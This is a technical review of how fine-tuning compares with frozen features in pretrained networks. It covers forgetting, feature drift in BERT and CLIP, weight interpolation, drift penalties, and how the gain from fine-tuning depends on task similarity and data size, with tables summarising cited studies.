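Fine-tuning can damage in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This ability is useful on almost any target task. Performance with such examples is called few-shot, and performance without them is called zero-shot. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyses how fine-tuning affects this ability in a simplified attention layer.

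The layer's prompt contains a new input x and example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) from a linear task. After pretraining on many random tasks, the layer predicts the answer for x by averaging the yᵢ, each weighted by how similar xᵢ is to x. The query and key matrices compute these similarities, and the value matrix determines what the layer averages. Without examples, the pretrained layer can only predict zero.

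Suppose one now fine-tunes all the weights to do a single task, y = θ₀·x plus noise, with no examples in the prompt. The solution stores θ₀ in the value matrix but stops comparing inputs. If someone then puts n examples in the prompt, the prediction is

[θ₀·x + Σ(θ₀·xᵢ + yᵢ/w)] / (n + 1),

where w is any positive constant. With no examples, this is θ₀·x, which is exactly right. Each added example contributes a term that has nothing to do with x, and with many examples the average tends to zero. The layer then does as badly as if it knew nothing, even on the task it was fine-tuned for.

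As a remedy, they propose training only the value matrix and freezing the query and key matrices. The errors below are for five-dimensional inputs, with an unlimited number of examples in the few-shot columns. Each error is a share of the variance in the noise-free answers, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting zero. The opposite task is y = −θ₀·x.

| Weights trained | Zero-shot, target task | Few-shot, target task | Few-shot, opposite task |
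|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Value matrix, with few-shot examples in training | 0.22 | 0 | 0.05 |

Freezing lowers zero-shot accuracy somewhat in this model, but the reduction shrinks as the number of input dimensions grows. Lee, Sohn and Lee saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on humanities questions without examples in the prompt. Full fine-tuning raised zero-shot accuracy but lowered accuracy with seven examples. Training only the value matrices gave about the same zero-shot accuracy and preserved few-shot accuracy. As in the artificial grammar, accuracy on the target task drops only when the test inputs differ from those in fine-tuning, here because the prompt contains examples.

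### How often the target task itself suffers

Almost all of these studies found forgetting, but none found that it lowered accuracy on ordinary test data for the target task. The artificial grammar study and the in-context learning study found harm on target tests with a different kind of input. Aguilar's results and Pandey's final accuracies go against the idea that the method that forgets more must do worse on new tasks.

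In the teacher–student experiments of Lee and colleagues, training on a first task could hurt performance on a second, but forgetting wasn't the cause. Students initially learned the second task faster when it resembled the first. Later, only those whose two tasks were nearly unrelated solved the second task, while the others stayed at a higher error. A student starting from random weights would have solved it without trouble. The students that failed had started from weights too closely shaped by the first task, so if anything they had kept too much of it.

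The best evidence that forgetting might harm the target task comes from replay, which mixes pretraining data into fine-tuning. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can improve performance on the target task, although researchers normally use it to protect old abilities and expect it to hurt target performance somewhat. They pretrained language models with 150 million parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or computer code. Without replay, fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction data to reach the same loss, 1.49 times as much mathematics and 1.09 times as much code.

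Replay also raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by up to 4.5% on web navigation and by 2% on questions in Basque. Kotha and Liang believe both tasks were rare in its pretraining.

The effect of similarity depends on how one measures it. Code was the furthest of the three domains from the web text, and replay saved the least data for code. But within a domain, replay helped most when the model had seen none of the target data in pretraining. When Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the code into pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt.

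Replay may produce these gains by reducing forgetting, since a model that learns mathematics from a small dataset still needs the general command of language it acquired from web text. But replay could also work by reducing overfitting. The models trained on the small target datasets repeatedly, and too many passes raised their test loss. Replaying equally varied text that exercises none of the abilities the target needs would help separate the two explanations. So would a frozen backbone, which can't forget, but Kotha and Liang didn't include one.

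Forgetting is also a weak explanation for the 2019 result that is hardest to explain, ELMo's worse performance on MNLI with fine-tuning than with feature extraction. The test sentences resembled the training sentences, so if fine-tuning had erased something ELMo needed for them, ELMo had ample opportunity to relearn it from MNLI's large training set.

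## Is change in the representation harmful in itself?

Freezing a backbone prevents its features from drifting. If drift were harmful in itself, freezing should help most on the tasks where fine-tuning would have changed the features most. But fine-tuning could bring its largest gains on those same tasks if drift is how a network learns the features it lacks. Drift may also affect the network's old abilities differently from its performance on the target task.

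### Which layers of BERT change

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base separately on MNLI; SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage; and dependency parsing, which links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. They measured drift on 5,000 words in context with a score that, like CKA, compares relations between examples and equals 1 when those relations are unchanged.

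The lowest layers hardly changed on any task. After fine-tuning on MNLI, even the second-highest layer had a similarity of 0.84 to the original. After SQuAD, the features stayed close to the originals up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply. Parsing changed the most layers, starting at layer 4 or 5.

Merchant and colleagues then froze more and more of the lower layers and fine-tuned the rest. MNLI accuracy held up as long as the last two layers were trainable. SQuAD needed more than three trainable layers, and parsing performance fell with the fewest layers frozen. Freezing therefore hurt performance most on the task where fine-tuning changed the features most. If drift were harmful in itself, we would expect the opposite, although three tasks are too few to establish a general relation.

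To find out what information survived, they trained small networks to predict linguistic labels from the features. The table gives the original BERT's F1 score, then the difference from that score for BERT after each kind of fine-tuning and for a BERT with random weights.

| Label | Original BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
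| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
| Semantic role | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Relation between two entities | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −40.5 |

Across all eight kinds of label tested, no score fell by more than 2.9 points, and scores already varied by about 0.7 points between repeated fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning on parsing caused the most drift, but it made phrase types easier to predict and lowered no other label's score by more than 2.5 points. The fine-tuned models may not use all the information about these labels, but a new head could still extract it.

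### How classes move

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) compared five BERT models, with 4 million to 110 million parameters, on five tasks. They trained the same kind of two-layer head on the original and fine-tuned features, which avoids the mismatch between heads in the 2019 study. Fine-tuning raised accuracy in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task.

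They also divided the examples into non-overlapping clusters, each containing a single label. In the smallest model, separating 17 parts of speech took 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. In BERT-base, a linear classifier could already separate the training classes perfectly on four of the five tasks, so the features didn't need to change. Fine-tuning still moved every class further from its nearest neighbour. But the pattern of distances between classes remained similar to the original, with a correlation above 0.5 even in the upper layers.

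One of their experiments tested whether the direction of such movement matters. The task was to label the function of a preposition, such as whether "at" introduces a time or a place. They fine-tuned BERT-base separately on this task, on the closely related task of labelling a preposition's role, and on part-of-speech tagging. They then trained a new head for the function task on the features from each fine-tuned model.

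| Fine-tuned on | Average change in distance between function classes | Accuracy on function task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 87.8 |
| Preposition function | +5.29 | 89.6 |
| Preposition role | +1.02 | 88.5 |
| Parts of speech | −1.68 | 83.2 |

Part-of-speech tagging gives every preposition the same label, so fine-tuning on it drew together classes that must stay apart for the function task. The distances changed only about a third as much as they did with fine-tuning on the function task, but in the wrong direction, and accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Since the head was new, the drop came from the features and not from a mismatch with an old head.

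### Drift and lost abilities in CLIP

CLIP matches images to captions, so it can classify images without being trained on the specific classes. Its accuracy without that training is called zero-shot accuracy. Fine-tuning CLIP on one dataset usually lowers its zero-shot accuracy on others.

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, tested whether feature drift can predict this loss. Xia adapted CLIP to satellite images and to pet breeds in 48 runs, using full fine-tuning and LoRA, four learning rates and three random seeds. Retention was the percentage of CLIP's original zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 that remained after adaptation. Xia measured drift on about 200 unlabelled images from each target task, so predicting the loss required no labelled CIFAR-100 data.

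CKA between the original and adapted features, averaged over all 12 layers, had a rank correlation of 0.96 with retention. The correlation was 0.92 for the first four layers alone, so the link isn't confined to the layers nearest the output. CKA measured after the first of six passes through the data predicted final retention as well as CKA measured at the end. Embedding drift, measured by the angle between old and new output vectors, had a correlation of −0.92 with retention. On two further target tasks, textures and traffic signs, the correlations were 0.95 for CKA and −0.94 for embedding drift.

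The size of the weight change predicted retention less reliably. The correlation was −0.84 in the main runs, but weight change was sometimes a poor basis for choosing between networks. Among the texture runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, the one with the smallest weight change kept only 23.0% of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, while another kept 86.2%. It also matters which weights change. On satellite images, training only the last layer at a high learning rate changed the weights more than full fine-tuning at a lower rate, yet retention was 83.8%, compared with 22.3% for full fine-tuning.

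The next table compares full fine-tuning and LoRA at the learning rates that gave the best validation accuracy.

| Target task | Method | Target accuracy (%) | CKA | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Full fine-tuning | 97.2 | 0.802 | 41.2 |
| Satellite images | LoRA | 95.2 | 0.900 | 86.4 |
| Pets | Full fine-tuning | 88.3 | 0.676 | 21.8 |
| Pets | LoRA | 89.9 | 0.935 | 97.7 |
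| Textures | Full fine-tuning | 71.8 | 0.743 | 21.4 |
| Textures | LoRA | 71.2 | 0.945 | 85.0 |
| Traffic signs | Full fine-tuning | 94.6 | 0.711 | 7.0 |
| Traffic signs | LoRA | 80.8 | 0.876 | 67.2 |

On every task, the method with more drift had much lower retention, but more drift did not mean lower target accuracy. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 14 points on traffic signs, and the two methods were within two points of each other on the other tasks. The amount of drift also did not fully determine retention. Full fine-tuning changed the features more on pets than on traffic signs, but its retention was three times as high on pets.

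Xia stresses that all of these findings are correlational. The learning rate is an obvious possible common cause. As it rose, retention after full fine-tuning on satellite images fell from 55.0% to 3.7%, and drift increased. Large steps might cause both the drift and the loss of old abilities, without the drift causing the loss. Comparing runs with the same method and target task doesn't rule this out, because those runs differ only in learning rate and random seed.

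Low retention may also exaggerate how much CLIP has forgotten, because the caption vectors act as an old head that may no longer suit the changed features. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured forgetting by training new linear heads. After the same size of CLIP was fine-tuned on satellite images, its accuracy on eight other datasets fell by an average of 5.7 points. The best satellite runs in Xia's study lost about 36 points of zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100. The test datasets and training settings differ, but the size of the gap suggests that much of the zero-shot loss came from a mismatch between the changed features and the old caption vectors.

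### Moving part of the way back

One way to go beyond correlation is to undo some of the change and see what happens. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, did this by averaging the weights of CLIP before and after fine-tuning. If θ₀ is the list of original weights and θ₁ the list of fine-tuned weights, the new network has weights

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

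where α runs from 0 for the original network to 1 for the fine-tuned one. This requires no further training. They fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet and on five shifted versions, including sketches and artworks.

| α | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| 0.1 | 80.4 | 75.5 |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
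| 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the shifted sets by 4.7 points, but the whole loss came from the last fifth of the path from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones. The first third improved accuracy on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets. Moving away from the pretrained weights was therefore harmful only beyond a certain point. The network at the midpoint was also more accurate than the fully fine-tuned one on ImageNet, the target task, so the second half of the change didn't help there either.

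Interpolation also worked on tasks where CLIP initially did badly. On satellite images from around the world, the original network scored 28.0%, the fine-tuned network 73.3% and the midpoint between them 73.0%. In the region where accuracy was lowest, the midpoint scored 49.5% and the fine-tuned network 46.0%. Xia found that interpolation also helped the network keep old abilities. At the midpoint, retention rose from 43.9% to 90.8%, and the network still identified 94.5% of the satellite images correctly.

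These results still don't establish that drift caused the loss, because interpolation changes both the head and the backbone. When Wortsman and colleagues froze the backbone and trained only the head, average accuracy on the shifted sets was 72.6%. Averaging the old and new heads raised it to 75.9% with no change to the features. Averaging the outputs of the original and fully fine-tuned networks also improved accuracy on shifted data, even though the fine-tuned network kept all of its drift.

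Part of the gain could come from combining two classifiers with different strengths. In the experiments with a frozen backbone, the original head was more confident than the trained one on shifted images and less confident on ordinary ImageNet images. An average of the two therefore tends to follow whichever is better on each kind of image. Interpolation with full fine-tuning may benefit from this effect as well as from undoing drift.

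### Limiting drift during training

Another approach is to limit drift during training. Mukhoti and colleagues added a penalty to the loss proportional to the squared distance between old and new features, averaged over the target images. They used features from several layers because preserving only the last layer's features did little to prevent forgetting. The table compares LP-FT with and without the penalty. The change on other tasks is an average over several datasets, each with a newly trained linear head.

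| Target task | Target accuracy, no penalty (%) | Target accuracy, penalty (%) | Change on other tasks, no penalty | Change on other tasks, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 97.5 | 97.0 | −8.7 | −0.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.7 | 99.5 | −6.0 | +2.6 |
| Satellite images | 98.9 | 98.2 | −3.8 | +1.3 |
| Traffic signs | 98.5 | 97.8 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| Textures | 72.2 | 75.3 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
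| ImageNet | 82.1 | 82.2 | −0.9 | +0.4 |

Across all ten target tasks, the drift penalty changed target accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.1 points, so most of the drift that caused forgetting was evidently unnecessary for the target task. L2-SP, which penalises changes in the weights rather than the features, also reduced forgetting but lowered accuracy on traffic signs by 3.5 points. The drift penalty still let the features change somewhat, and average accuracy on the other tasks rose in eight of the ten cases, so limited drift can help on those tasks.

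Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Protection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested how fine-tuning affects accuracy when the data for the target task shift. Fine-tuning CLIP on photographs of objects raised its accuracy on photographs from 84.6% to 99.0% but lowered its accuracy on sketches of the same kinds of object from 65.7% to 58.1%. At several points during training, they fitted a new linear head to the sketches. The new head's accuracy fell too, so the features themselves had become less useful for sketches. When they penalised changes in the network's outputs, the fine-tuned model scored 98.9% on photographs and 64.9% on sketches.

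This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers restrained the network and the damage shrank. But a penalty during training also changes which weights the network reaches, so it could help in ways other than limiting drift. Activation patching is more direct because it changes the features while leaving the weights alone. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) used it to find which layers caused forgetting. The researchers replaced a fine-tuned model's activations with ones saved before fine-tuning, then measured how much of its old performance returned. The same test on shifted target data could help show whether drift also lowers accuracy there.

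### Amount, direction or unevenness

Large drift is a useful sign that a network may have lost old abilities, especially when comparing runs on the same target task. It is a poor guide to performance on the target task, where large changes can accompany large gains. Some of the drift may also be harmless because a new head could undo it.

The direction of a change is more clearly linked to harm than its size. In the preposition experiment, a small movement in the wrong direction did damage, while a larger one in the right direction helped. Some drift has no useful direction, such as the random noise that Luo and colleagues blame for the slow decay of unused features. This drift can erase old knowledge without helping the network learn anything about the target task.

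The distortion theory concerns uneven change, where some inputs' features change more than others'. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT on MNLI or SQuAD changed the features of sentences from those datasets much more than those of Wikipedia sentences. This unevenness isn't necessarily harmful, because leaving the features of other text alone helps preserve old abilities. It causes trouble when one head has to handle both groups of inputs, but Merchant and colleagues didn't test accuracy in that situation.

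Zhou and Srikumar measured a different kind of unevenness, between training and test examples. Before fine-tuning, the distances between classes followed a similar pattern in both sets, but the match weakened afterwards. It was weakest, with a correlation of 0.44, in the one combination of model and task where fine-tuning lowered accuracy, from 86.3% to 85.1% on preposition function. But that loss is about five of the 457 test examples. BERT-base gained 6.7 points on preposition role with a correlation of 0.52, so a weak match doesn't reliably indicate harm.

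*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) separates the two possibilities more directly by measuring how far a language model's features for a set of entities move and how much the entities rearrange relative to one another. Self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to its own earlier outputs, reduced both, so the comparison can't show which matters more. The case against uneven drift therefore still rests mainly on the proof by Kumar and colleagues, since the imbalance they measured in real networks was small. A better test would keep the average drift the same, vary how evenly it is spread across inputs, and compare accuracy on shifted data.

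## Does the gain from fine-tuning rise or fall with similarity?

The ELMo and BERT results suggest that fine-tuning gains most over feature extraction when the target task resembles pretraining. The rule of thumb in computer vision implies the opposite. Both could be right, because some of the explanations predict different patterns for small and large target datasets.

### What each explanation predicts

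The gain in this table is the score after fine-tuning minus the score with a frozen backbone. The test data resemble the target training data except where the table lists a shift.

| Explanation | Similar task, little data | Similar task, much data | Dissimilar task, little data | Dissimilar task, much data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Close to zero, either way | Small gain | Loss | Large gain |
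| Feature distortion | Loss, mainly on unfamiliar inputs | Loss on shifted data only | Unclear, since the features are poor anyway | Gain |
| Fit to the pretraining objective | Gain | Gain | Loss | Loss or small gain |
| Training recipe | Loss if steps are too large or too few | Loss if steps are too large | Loss if steps are too few | Gain, but smaller if steps are too small |
| Forgetting | Loss if the data don't cover every ability the task needs | Little effect | Little effect, since the task needs few old abilities | Little effect |

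Large datasets give the clearest test, because there missing features should make the gain from fine-tuning larger on dissimilar tasks, while a poor fit to the pretraining objective should make it smaller. With little data, both explanations predict that fine-tuning does badly on dissimilar tasks, so that result can't distinguish between them. The predictions for objective fit are also the vaguest, because nobody has specified how much data would make up for a poor fit.

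### Older evidence from image networks

Stanford's course on image networks, CS231n, taught a rule with four cases. A set of notes on the course, *Transfer Learning and Fine-tuning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), gives it as follows:

| Target dataset | Similar to the pretraining data | Very different from the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Train a linear classifier on the network's features | Train a linear classifier on features from an earlier layer |
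| Large | Fine-tune | Train from scratch, although pretrained weights are often still a better start |

In this version, the choice to freeze the network depends on the amount of data, and similarity is used to choose how much of the network to keep. Early layers detect edges and patches of colour, which are useful for many tasks, while later layers are more specific to the original classes. The rule doesn't show whether the gain from fine-tuning is larger on similar tasks or on different ones.

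In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured how much less useful the later layers are for a distant task. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes in half in two ways. One split was random, which made the halves similar. Each had several kinds of cat, for example. The other split separated man-made things from natural things. They trained an eight-layer network on one half, copied its lower layers, and trained new layers above them to classify the other half.

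With seven frozen layers, accuracy was 8 points lower than with training from scratch when the halves were similar and 25 points lower when they were dissimilar. For the similar halves, Yosinski and colleagues also fine-tuned the copied layers. This beat training from scratch by about 2 points when they copied at least five layers, so fine-tuning gained about 10 points over freezing. They report no fine-tuned results for the dissimilar halves, but the gain there would be smaller than 10 points only if fine-tuning did more than 15 points worse than training from scratch. That is very unlikely with more than half a million training images, so with this much data, the gain almost certainly falls as similarity rises.

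The same experiments found that freezing layers can lower accuracy even when the pretraining and target tasks are identical. Yosinski and colleagues froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones on the same classes as before. Accuracy fell when the split between frozen and retrained layers was in the middle of the network, particularly after layer 4 or 5, apparently because neighbouring layers had come to depend on each other in ways that the new upper layers couldn't relearn alone. Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the drop.

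In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) compared fine-tuning with training a linear classifier on frozen features, using 16 networks pretrained on ImageNet and 12 datasets with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. Fine-tuning did better in 179 of the 192 comparisons. Averaged over the networks, it was significantly better on every dataset except Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects much like ImageNet's. The gain was generally larger on larger datasets but still substantial on the smallest, a set of flowers.

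When Kornblith and colleagues cut the datasets to between 47 and 800 images in total, frozen features did as well as fine-tuning or better. With more images, fine-tuning did better. On some tasks, however, the pretrained weights soon made little difference. With about 8,000 photographs of 196 car models, one network reached 93.3% after fine-tuning and 92.7% when trained from scratch. ImageNet has thousands of photographs of cars but only ten broad classes for them, so pretraining did little to teach the network the differences between car models. The linear model of Tahir and colleagues behaves similarly once there are more examples than input dimensions.

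The gain also depended on how the network was pretrained. Four common training settings, including dropout and label smoothing, changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point but lowered accuracy with frozen features about as much as switching from the best of the 16 networks to the worst. They had much less effect after fine-tuning. Two networks with the same architecture and pretraining data can therefore gain very different amounts from fine-tuning on the same target task.

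### Controlling how closely two tasks are related

The 12 datasets differ in size, difficulty and other ways besides their similarity to ImageNet. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, varied only the relation between the tasks. They joined two pictures of digits side by side, pretrained a network to name the left-hand digit, and then adapted it to name the right-hand one. The two digits were the same with probability β, and otherwise they chose the right-hand digit at random, so the correlation between the two labels equals β.

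In most of their experiments, Mohamud and Brink use "fine-tuning" to mean training only a new output layer, which is linear probing. Accuracy on the right digit rose steadily with β, as expected if a related task leaves more useful features behind. Even at β = 0, when using the right digit didn't help with pretraining, accuracy was well above the 10% expected from guessing, reaching about 49% for a simple network when both digits were handwritten. The random starting weights had preserved some information about the right half of the picture, and pretraining hadn't removed it.

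Mohamud and Brink tested the gain from fine-tuning directly by freezing fewer and fewer of the lower layers and retraining the rest. Retraining more layers improved accuracy, but by less when the tasks were more closely correlated. Data was plentiful, since they drew 60,000 new images for every training pass, and the result matches the missing-features explanation's prediction. This is probably the cleanest evidence on the question, although the networks were small and the tasks easy.

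In an experiment with ordinary photographs, they also report that fine-tuning gives a greater boost on less related tasks. They took a network trained to tell dogs from cats and adapted it to tell camels from beds. It did well even before retraining, perhaps because dogs and camels are mostly outdoors while cats and beds are mostly indoors. But the boost they report is the difference between using the old output layer and fitting a new one. The backbone is frozen in both cases, so the comparison doesn't measure the gain from fine-tuning it.

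### Which layers need to change

Two target tasks can be equally unlike pretraining but need changes in different parts of the network. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained image networks on a large dataset, then adapted them to a small, altered one. They compared fine-tuning the whole network with fine-tuning one block of layers at a time.

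The best block to tune depended on what had changed. For blurred or otherwise corrupted images, tuning the first block worked best, beating full fine-tuning by almost 3 points on average. A middle block was best for new subtypes of the same categories, such as different vegetables. The last layer was best when the relation between features and labels had changed. In one such task, the researchers renumbered the ten classes in reverse order.

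A two-layer network shows why. Its backbone B produces the features φ(Bx), where φ is applied to each number separately, and its head v produces the prediction v·φ(Bx). If a corruption multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A, replacing B with BA⁻¹ restores the old features exactly, so v needn't change. In general, changing v alone couldn't restore the old predictions. If instead every correct answer changes sign, replacing v with −v is enough. Feature extraction by linear probing trains only v, so it is ideal for the sign change but may fail on the corrupted inputs.

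Lee and colleagues also tested a CLIP-pretrained network on two natural shifts. The scores are percent accuracy on tissue images from a new hospital and on satellite photographs from a different period and mix of regions.

| Weights trained | Tissue images | Satellite photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| First (embedding) layer | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three layers | 92.5 | 39.8 |
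| Last three layers | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

Full fine-tuning beat training only the last layer by about 2 points on both tasks, a difference within the variation between runs. The more useful result is that the tissue images needed a change at the bottom of the network, where lighting and staining matter, while the satellite photographs needed one near the top. A single similarity score could not have predicted either location.

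Choosing the right block to fine-tune helps mainly when data are scarce. On corrupted images, its advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as the number of training images grew, and Lee and colleagues expect training more layers to help when data are plentiful.

### Satellite images

Two comparisons from 2026 tested large networks pretrained on satellite data. The first, *Now We Know?* (Schindlegger, Bounegta and colleagues, 2026), adapted the networks TerraMind and THOR to tasks such as mapping floods and burnt land. Most scores are the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class divided by their combined area, averaged over classes and multiplied here by 100.

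With all the training data, fine-tuning TerraMind gained 0.8 points on floods and 6.3 on burn scars. Schindlegger and colleagues attribute the difference to similarity. TerraMind's pretraining included land-cover maps, which suit flood mapping, while the burn-scar images came from a product that blends two satellite systems. They also varied the amount of data, and the table gives the gain from fine-tuning with the same large head, averaged over three runs.

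| Network and task | 5% of data | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraMind, floods | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| TerraMind, burn scars | +0.4 | +2.3 | +3.5 | +4.7 |
| THOR, floods | +2.4 | −0.2 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| THOR, burn scars | −1.8 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.9 |

TerraMind's results closely fit the missing-features explanation. Fine-tuning makes little difference at any training-set size on the task that its features suit. On the other task, the gain starts near zero with 25 images and grows with every increase in data. THOR's results don't show this pattern on the same two tasks, and its gains are mostly too small to interpret.

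Fine-tuning helped TerraMind most on sea ice, where a linear head scored 9.2 on the frozen model and 62.7 with fine-tuning. TerraMind's pretraining had included the kind of radar images used in this task, so similar inputs did not guarantee useful features. Much of the gain also depended on the head. With a larger head that read four layers of the backbone, the frozen model scored 42.3 and the fine-tuned one 55.8, which cut the gain from 53.5 points to 13.5.

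THOR is a network that can divide an image into patches of different sizes, and on sea ice, whether fine-tuning helped depended on the patch size. With the smallest patches, fine-tuning raised the score from 64.2 to 87.3. With patches four times as wide, it lowered the score from 61.9 to 56.9, and with the widest patches, from 58.1 to 54.0. The task, training data and pretrained weights were the same throughout, so neither similarity nor the amount of data can explain the reversal. Schindlegger and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can damage the backbone when the patches are too coarse.

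A bad combination of settings may be a better explanation. All of these scores come from the large head. Fine-tuned THOR scored 73.0 with a linear head and the patches at which fine-tuning lost 5 points, higher than the frozen network with the large head. The main experiments also used a single random seed, and the sea-ice data showed signs of an unstable training-test split.

Two other tasks used airborne cameras that record hundreds of narrow colour bands, unlike any sensor in pretraining. Frozen features did better at detecting methane leaks, which had few labelled images. Fine-tuning gave the best results at predicting soil properties, which had 1,732 training patches. This fits the four-case rule for distant tasks, but these are also different kinds of task, so the amount of data may not be the only reason for the difference.

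The second comparison comes from *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026), which tested networks on satellite images of ten kinds of infrastructure, such as airports and substations. Fine-tuning beat linear probing for all six networks that could be trained both ways, with the full training set and with 30% of it. The scores below are F1 after training on the full set, averaged over the classes and multiplied by 100.

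| Network | Pretraining | Linear probe | Fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatlasPretrain S2 | Satellite images with labels for eight of the ten classes | 24.3 | 55.9 | +31.6 |
| OlmoEarth | Satellite images including the same eight kinds of site | 28.1 | 54.0 | +25.9 |
| Prithvi | Satellite images at a coarser resolution | 30.1 | 53.1 | +23.0 |
| DINOv3 | Photographs from the web | 37.6 | 57.9 | +20.3 |
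| SatlasPretrain S1 | Satellite radar, from the same project as S2 | 21.0 | 36.1 | +15.1 |
| CROMA | Satellite images and radar | 29.1 | 34.1 | +5.0 |

The gain here appears to rise with similarity. The network that had trained on labels for most of the target classes gained the most, over 11 points more than one pretrained on ordinary photographs. But the networks also differ in size, architecture and the inputs they received. CROMA, for instance, received only half of the bands it is designed to take.

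The low scores for the linear probes are suspicious too. Frozen features from a network trained to find airports and solar farms should make them easier to classify than features from a network trained mostly on web photographs, but they did much worse. Guthrie and colleagues trained every probe with the same learning rate for 25 passes through the data, while they adjusted the fine-tuning settings for each network. The probes may have been undertrained, which would exaggerate the gains from fine-tuning. SatlasPretrain may also hold the relevant information in a form that a linear head on its final features can't use.

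### Medical images

In medical imaging, the choice of test set can also change the result. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies, 473 of which compared adaptations of the same pretrained network. They found no consistent ranking of frozen, partly updated and fully updated networks.

Two of the comparisons they describe fit the table of predictions well. Pai and colleagues adapted a network pretrained on three-dimensional CT scans. With all the labelled data, fine-tuning reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across classes) of 0.804, against 0.779 for frozen features. With fewer labels, fine-tuning lost more accuracy than frozen features did. Enda and colleagues adapted UNI, a network pretrained on microscope images of tissue, to classify brain tumours. The two methods did about equally well on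 local patients, but frozen features did better on patients from an outside collection. The distortion theory predicts this kind of out-of-distribution loss, but the comparison doesn't test whether distortion caused it.

Two other comparisons gave conflicting results when they partly fine-tuned RETFound, a network pretrained on images of the retina. In one, unfreezing the top four layers raised the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, from 0.987 to 0.997. In the other, unfreezing the top two layers lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 77.1%, though the same change made almost no difference to another medical network. Phuntsho and colleagues conclude that the value of partial fine-tuning depends on the network and on which layers are trained.

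### How much the three conditions reconcile

The amount of target data, the overlap between the features and the task, and the choice of test set together explain much of the disagreement. With a few hundred examples or fewer, frozen features often match or beat fine-tuning, whether or not the tasks are similar. With thousands of examples and ordinary test data, fine-tuning usually does better, and in the experiments that controlled similarity, its gain was larger on less related tasks. On shifted test data, good frozen features can outperform fine-tuning even when the target dataset is large.

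The gain from fine-tuning can therefore rise with similarity when data are scarce and fall with similarity when data are plentiful, as it does between 30 and 60 degrees in the linear model. No experiment on a large network has yet shown this full reversal. TerraMind's results show part of it: the gap between its gains on burn scars and floods widened with more data, but fine-tuning never did clearly worse on the more distant task.

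Researchers often judge feature overlap by how well the frozen features perform, so overlap needs care as an explanation for the gain from fine-tuning. The gain is the fine-tuned score minus the frozen score. If several networks reach about the same score after fine-tuning, those with the lowest frozen scores must have the largest gains, whatever made those scores low. In the infrastructure comparison, the top four networks have fine-tuned scores within 5 points of one another, and their gains fall as their frozen scores rise. Treating a low frozen score as low overlap would make this arithmetic look like evidence that larger gains come with low overlap. Yosinski and colleagues, and Mohamud and Brink, avoid the problem by fixing the relation between the tasks before measuring either method.

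The gain from fine-tuning also depends on the head. TerraMind's gain on sea ice fell by 40 points with a larger head, which is more than the difference in gain between any two of the infrastructure networks. Studies that use linear heads will tend to find large gains on dissimilar tasks, while studies that put a large head on the frozen network, as Peters and colleagues did, will tend to find smaller gains or none.

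The most important unexplained result is that ELMo does worse on MNLI with fine-tuning than with feature extraction. The suspected causes are a limited head and imperfect training, but nobody has tested them on that task. Differences in training could also explain the opposite results for RETFound and the large gain for SatlasPretrain, but the published comparisons can't confirm this.

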